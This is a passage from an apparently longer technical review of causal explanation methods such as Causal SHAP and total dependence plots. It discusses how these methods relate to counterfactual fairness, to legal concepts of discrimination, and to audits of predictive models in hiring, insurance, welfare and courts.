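Several recent methods learn the causal graph from data. *Causal SHAP* (Ng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) learns it with the PC algorithm, uses it to fill in the unrevealed inputs, and weights each input's share of the prediction by its estimated effect on the real outcome. An input with no causal path to the outcome gets zero, however heavily the model relies on it, and the method then rescales the remaining shares to account for the whole prediction. This would be a serious drawback in an audit, because a model's reliance on a spurious input would disappear from the explanation.

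Salgado, Kendall and Ceberio (2026), in *Causal Discovery for Explainable AI*, use a learned causal graph as the explanation. Their graph, learned from the records of 891 Titanic passengers, shows sex, ticket class and age as the main drivers of survival. It describes the passengers, not a trained model. A decision tree and SHAP picked out the same features, but both detect associations, so their agreement is weak evidence for the direction of the arrows. Salgado and colleagues have not tested the method on data with a known causal structure. *A Causal Argumentation Method for Explainability of Machine Learning Models* (2026) uses an algorithm that allows for hidden common causes, but still treats the learned graphs only as candidate hypotheses.

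Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026), in *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, start from a given causal model instead. They search for the smallest sets of inputs whose change would alter a neural network's prediction, taking into account how those inputs affect the others. The method handles only yes-or-no variables. In a case study on food assistance in the United States, a network flags households for review for possible benefit errors, and the causal model comes from the programme's eligibility regulations. When Strobel and colleagues treated the inputs as independent, the median number of causes rose from 23 to 50, and 14.9% of them were spurious. They count a cause as spurious if their causal model rules it out, so the 14.9% figure depends on that model being right. Written regulations are a firmer basis for a causal graph than most analysts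 have, because they specify how some of a household's recorded figures follow from others.

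## How do the plots connect to Loftus's work on fairness?

Loftus was using causal models to judge whether algorithms treat people fairly six years before the plots appeared. A total dependence plot for gender or race in effect illustrates the fairness definition from that work. The plots share that definition's main difficulty, which is that the analyst has to imagine changing a person's gender or race and decide what else would change.

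### Counterfactual fairness as a flat curve

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a prediction fair to a person if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different demographic group. Let A be the protected attribute, such as race or gender, X the person's other recorded attributes and Ŷ the prediction. The definition requires

P( Ŷ under do(A = a) is y | X = x, A = a ) = P( Ŷ under do(A = a′) is y | X = x, A = a )

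for every prediction y, every alternative value a′ and every combination of x and a. Both sides describe the same person. On the left, A keeps its actual value. On the right, A changes and so does everything it causes, by the same steps of abduction, action and prediction that the plots use.

One of their examples is a car insurer that predicts accidents. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. Members of one race also prefer red cars, but they are no more aggressive and have no more accidents than anyone else. If the insurer predicts accidents from car colour alone, it charges members of that race more, even though the model doesn't use race. Leaving race out causes this unfairness. In a linear version of the example, a regression on both colour and race is counterfactually fair, because it can use race to subtract the part of the colour preference that is unrelated to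 aggression.

Kusner and colleagues prove that a prediction is counterfactually fair if it uses only variables that the protected attribute A does not affect. These can include the noise terms, which the analyst estimates by abduction. The definition doesn't require accuracy, so a model that gives everyone the same prediction satisfies it.

In a total dependence plot for A, the height of a person's curve at a′ is the prediction after do(A = a′), computed with that person's own noise. If abduction determines the noise exactly, the two sides of the equation are the curve's heights at two points, and they are equal for every a′ only if the curve is flat. A model is therefore counterfactually fair if every possible person has a flat curve, though a plot can show only the people in the explanatory dataset. If the noise remains uncertain, the definition requires only that the distribution of predictions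 be the same for every value of A.

A flat average curve is not enough to show that a model is fair, because opposite effects can cancel, as in the random-sign example. If changing gender would raise the score by 10 points for half the applicants and lower it by 10 for the other half, the average effect would be zero even though the model treats every applicant unfairly.

Effects can also cancel within one person. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, describes models that favour a group through one input and penalise it through another, so that the final scores look equal. If the two effects cancel exactly for each person, even the individual total curves are flat, and the model is counterfactually fair. Ferrara proposes a test that doesn't need a causal model. He trains a second model to predict the protected attribute from the Shapley values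 of the first model's predictions, and treats accuracy above chance as evidence of unequal treatment. But the second model could also succeed because an input such as experience differs between the groups, whether or not that difference is a legitimate basis for the decision.

### An attribute the model never sees

A PDP for an attribute that the model doesn't use is always flat, because changing the attribute doesn't change the model's inputs. Loftus and colleagues make the same point about SHAP in their slides. This is true of marginal SHAP values, but conditional SHAP values can be nonzero for an unused attribute.

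A causal dependence plot can show the effect of an attribute z even when the model f does not take z as an input. Loftus and colleagues call this application a causal bridge. The analyst adds z to the explanatory causal model and defines a new function, f_drop(x, z) = f(x), which accepts z but ignores it. Setting z changes the inputs it causes, and those changes affect the prediction.

Suppose that being a woman lowers work experience by 4 years and that a hiring model's score is five times experience. A woman with 6 years of experience scores 30. For the PDP, the analyst changes her gender, leaves her experience at 6 and gets 30 again. For the total dependence plot, the analyst works out that she would have had 10 years as a man, which gives 50. So the PDP is flat, and the total dependence plot shows a gap of 20 points.

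Suppose the employer now corrects the score by crediting women with four extra years, as the insurer's regression corrects for race. The woman scores 50, the same as she would as a man with 10 years of experience, so the total curve is flat and the score is counterfactually fair. But the PDP now shows a 20-point advantage for women, because it compares her with a man who has only 6 years. An auditor who relied on PDPs would therefore approve the first model and object to the second.

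### Direct and indirect discrimination

The law makes a similar distinction. Álvarez and Ruggieri (2024) explain in *Mutatis Mutandis* that, in European Union law, direct discrimination means using the protected attribute for a decision, and indirect discrimination means using a supposedly neutral attribute that carries information about it. The corresponding US terms are disparate treatment and disparate impact. Loftus and colleagues argue in their slides that PDPs and SHAP usually show only direct effects and so detect only direct discrimination. Indirect discrimination depends on how the inputs affect one another, which a total dependence plot takes into account.

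The match is loose, however. Indirect discrimination can be lawful if it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means, which courts decide case by case. A plot can show the size of a gap but not whether the employer has a good reason for it. The corrected hiring score is counterfactually fair, but it uses gender openly, so it might count as direct discrimination. Some legal scholars argue that a model discriminates directly if it infers the protected attribute from other inputs, even though its PDP for that attribute would be flat.

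Courts and researchers test for discrimination by comparing the person who complains with a similar person from another group, called the comparator. Álvarez and Ruggieri distinguish two ways to choose one. In their example, a university grants tenure on the number of publications alone and turns down Clara, a mother with 12 papers. Mike also has 12 papers and didn't get tenure. He is the *ceteris paribus* (all else equal) comparator, and Clara's claim fails when she is compared with him. Vincent has 18 papers and got tenure. If motherhood reduced Clara's output by about six papers, he is the *mutatis mutandis* (with the appropriate adjustments made) comparator, and his tenure supports her claim.

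Mike corresponds to the ICE query, in which gender changes and publications don't, and Vincent corresponds to the total dependence query. When the protected attribute doesn't affect the other attributes, the two comparators are the same, and so are the two plots. Álvarez and Ruggieri regard any definition of similarity as a normative decision, and they don't say that Vincent is the right choice. Choosing him holds the university responsible for a gap that may come largely from how couples divide childcare, while choosing Mike excludes that gap from the case.

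### Allowing some pathways

An auditor can accept some indirect effects and reject others. In the 2021 slides *Causality and the normative dimensions of machine learning*, Loftus discusses a moving company that scores applicants partly on a weightlifting test. Gender affects the test result, but the company argues that lifting is a necessary qualification. If the auditor agrees, only the gender gap in scores that results from the test is acceptable.

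A partially controlled dependence plot can separate them. In an invented example, the score is five times experience plus the test result, and being a woman lowers experience by four years and the test result by 10 points. The total gap is 30 points. If the auditor fixes the test result at 50 for everyone and lets experience respond, the gap is 20 points. If the auditor fixes experience instead, it is 10. These two gaps add up to the total because the score is a sum. If the model multiplied the two inputs, the remaining gap would depend on the value at which the auditor fixed the test result.

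The plots also let one party build the model and another supply the causal assumptions. Loftus and colleagues point out that a company may care only about accuracy and have no reason to study how the model's inputs affect one another. A regulator may know more because it specialises in audits, or the law may require it to assume that some pathways are acceptable and others are not. The auditor only needs to query the model. In the position paper on pragmatism, Loftus adds that if the parties disagree about only one pathway, they don't need to test the rest of the graph.

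The verdict can still be mistaken. *Causal Humility* (2026) notes that conclusions about fairness can change substantially with the assumed causal model, and warns against giving a claim more authority than the evidence for its graph supports. In the hiring example, if a company convinced the regulator that gender has no effect on experience, the plot would show a flat line instead of a 20-point gap.

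### What a black-box audit can miss

Hansen and Loftus (2023), in *Model-Agnostic Auditing*, examine what happens when an outside auditor has only PDPs and ICE curves. They identify four limitations:

- **Data dependence.** If the auditor's data come from a biased sample, the audit may miss unfairness that arose in the selection.
- **Mediators and proxies.** A PDP can't show the effect of an attribute that the model doesn't use, and it can hide discrimination that runs through other inputs.
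- **Interaction.** Averaging can hide effects that differ between people, though ICE curves help.
- **Attrition.** People may drop out of the data at rates that depend on age, health or income. This can violate the back-door criterion, and the PDP may then show an association that is not causal.

Their simulation combines these problems. It has 2,000 job seekers, whose age and gender affect whether they apply, how much experience they have and whether they get an interview. One gender applies at a rate of 23% and the other at 63%, for an overall rate of 42%. These rates imply that the first group makes up about half of the job seekers but only about 29% of the applicants. The models are trained on the applicants' records. Experience rises with age at a different rate for each gender. Age itself raises the chance of an interview for one gender and lowers it for the other, which is direct discrimination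 in the training data.

Hansen and Loftus plotted PDPs for a model that uses only experience, fitted once to the applicants and once to the whole population. They compared these with PDPs drawn separately by gender for a model that also uses age, gender and their interactions. The experience-only model can't show that age and gender affect interviews, because neither is an input. A single PDP for age from the larger model would average a pattern that rises for one gender with one that falls for the other. *Explainable Machine Learning for Fairness*, a poster by Loftus, Hansen and Bynum on the same simulation, adds a third model that includes age and gender without interactions. That model can't give age opposite effects for the two genders, so even separate PDPs by gender would not show the reversal.

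A total dependence plot for gender would show the part of the effect that runs through experience, even for the experience-only model. It would still leave out the people who never applied, so the auditor would need data on them or a causal model of who applies.

Hansen and Loftus go further and question the use of any model-agnostic explanation in a black-box audit. Their evidence is narrower, since they simulated one hiring process and did not test SHAP. Causal dependence plots are themselves model-agnostic, so the conclusion must be about explanations that use only the model's inputs and outputs.

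### Can anyone intervene on race?

A total dependence plot for race begins by setting a person's race to a different value. The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann objects to this kind of reasoning. According to Álvarez and Ruggieri, her argument is that comparing people who differ only in skin colour fails to capture how race affects every other aspect of their lives. Kohler-Hausmann and the philosopher Lily Hu are also suspicious of any attempt to measure a causal effect of race.

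Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2024) state in *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* that an intervention on one variable assumes it is separate enough from the others to change by itself. Census categories such as race, ethnicity and birthplace often help to define one another, so changing one while leaving the others' equations alone may make as little sense as changing x while holding x² fixed. A PDP for race avoids this problem only because it overwrites entries in a table, which gives an auditor no information about indirect discrimination.

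In the position paper, Loftus replies that doubts about whether a racial category measures anything well defined apply to every model that contains one, so critics shouldn't raise them only against causal models. But Loftus accepts that the argument about manipulation is a reasonable criticism of causal models in particular, and suggests that researchers may be able to adapt these models. The 2021 slides show a graph in which race causes an outcome beside one in which racism does, to make the point that explicit graphs let people say exactly what they disagree about. This is a good reason to draw the graph, but it doesn't show that setting someone's race is a meaningful operation.

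Álvarez and Ruggieri respond with their own *mutatis mutandis* comparator, which answers the complaint that a comparison with all else equal ignores the consequences of race. But their implementation still sets the protected attribute to a new value, so the problem of separability remains. The objection is weaker for attributes that policy can change. *Equality, Equity, and Causality in Fairness Research* (2026), a commentary on fairness in testing, gives socioeconomic status as an example and asks how a person of high status would have performed if their status had been low.

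Bynum and colleagues use backtracking counterfactuals to show inequality between groups without changing anyone's group. They keep all the equations and the person's group fixed, and ask what different starting conditions would explain a different outcome. In their example, an employer makes an offer to anyone who belongs to the majority group or has the right qualifications. A rejected minority applicant could have received an offer only with better qualifications, while a majority applicant gets one regardless of qualifications.

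A model meets their main criterion if the conditions that could lead a person to a given outcome have the same distribution as in the whole population. The analyst chooses which conditions count as part of a person's opportunity. In simulated hiring data with qualifications balanced across age groups, every model that didn't use age or age-related circumstances met the criterion. When those circumstances affected one of the qualifications, no model met the criterion, and even random decisions would have failed. A failure can therefore reflect inequality among the applicants, not only how the model makes decisions. In real data on law students, no predictor, including one designed to be counterfactually fair, met the criterion once the researchers counted entrance exam scores as part of opportunity. Causal dependence plots can't display these quantities in their current form because their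 horizontal axis represents an intervention.

### From predictions to decisions

The London School of Economics (LSE), where Loftus works, lists no fairness paper by Loftus later than 2024. But Loftus and Hu, with 33 co-authors, wrote the working paper *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025). They argue that introducing a predictive model into a court, hospital or welfare office is a change of policy, so researchers should study its effects on decisions and on people's lives as well as its accuracy.

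One of their examples is supervised release, which lets defendants await trial outside jail under certain conditions. A court could reserve it for the defendants with the highest predicted risk of missing their hearing, or for those whose attendance it would improve the most. If Y(1) is the outcome under supervision and Y(0) is the outcome without it, the first policy selects people by E[Y(0) | X] and the second by E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X]. The two policies can select different people. An auditor can't learn who would benefit from supervision by checking the risk score for counterfactual fairness.

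People may also disregard the prediction. Liu and colleagues describe a large pilot in which caseworkers largely ignored a tool that recommended employment programmes for jobseekers. A flat total dependence curve for race would show that a score doesn't change with race under the assumed causal model, but the decisions of the judge or caseworker who reads the score could still depend on race.
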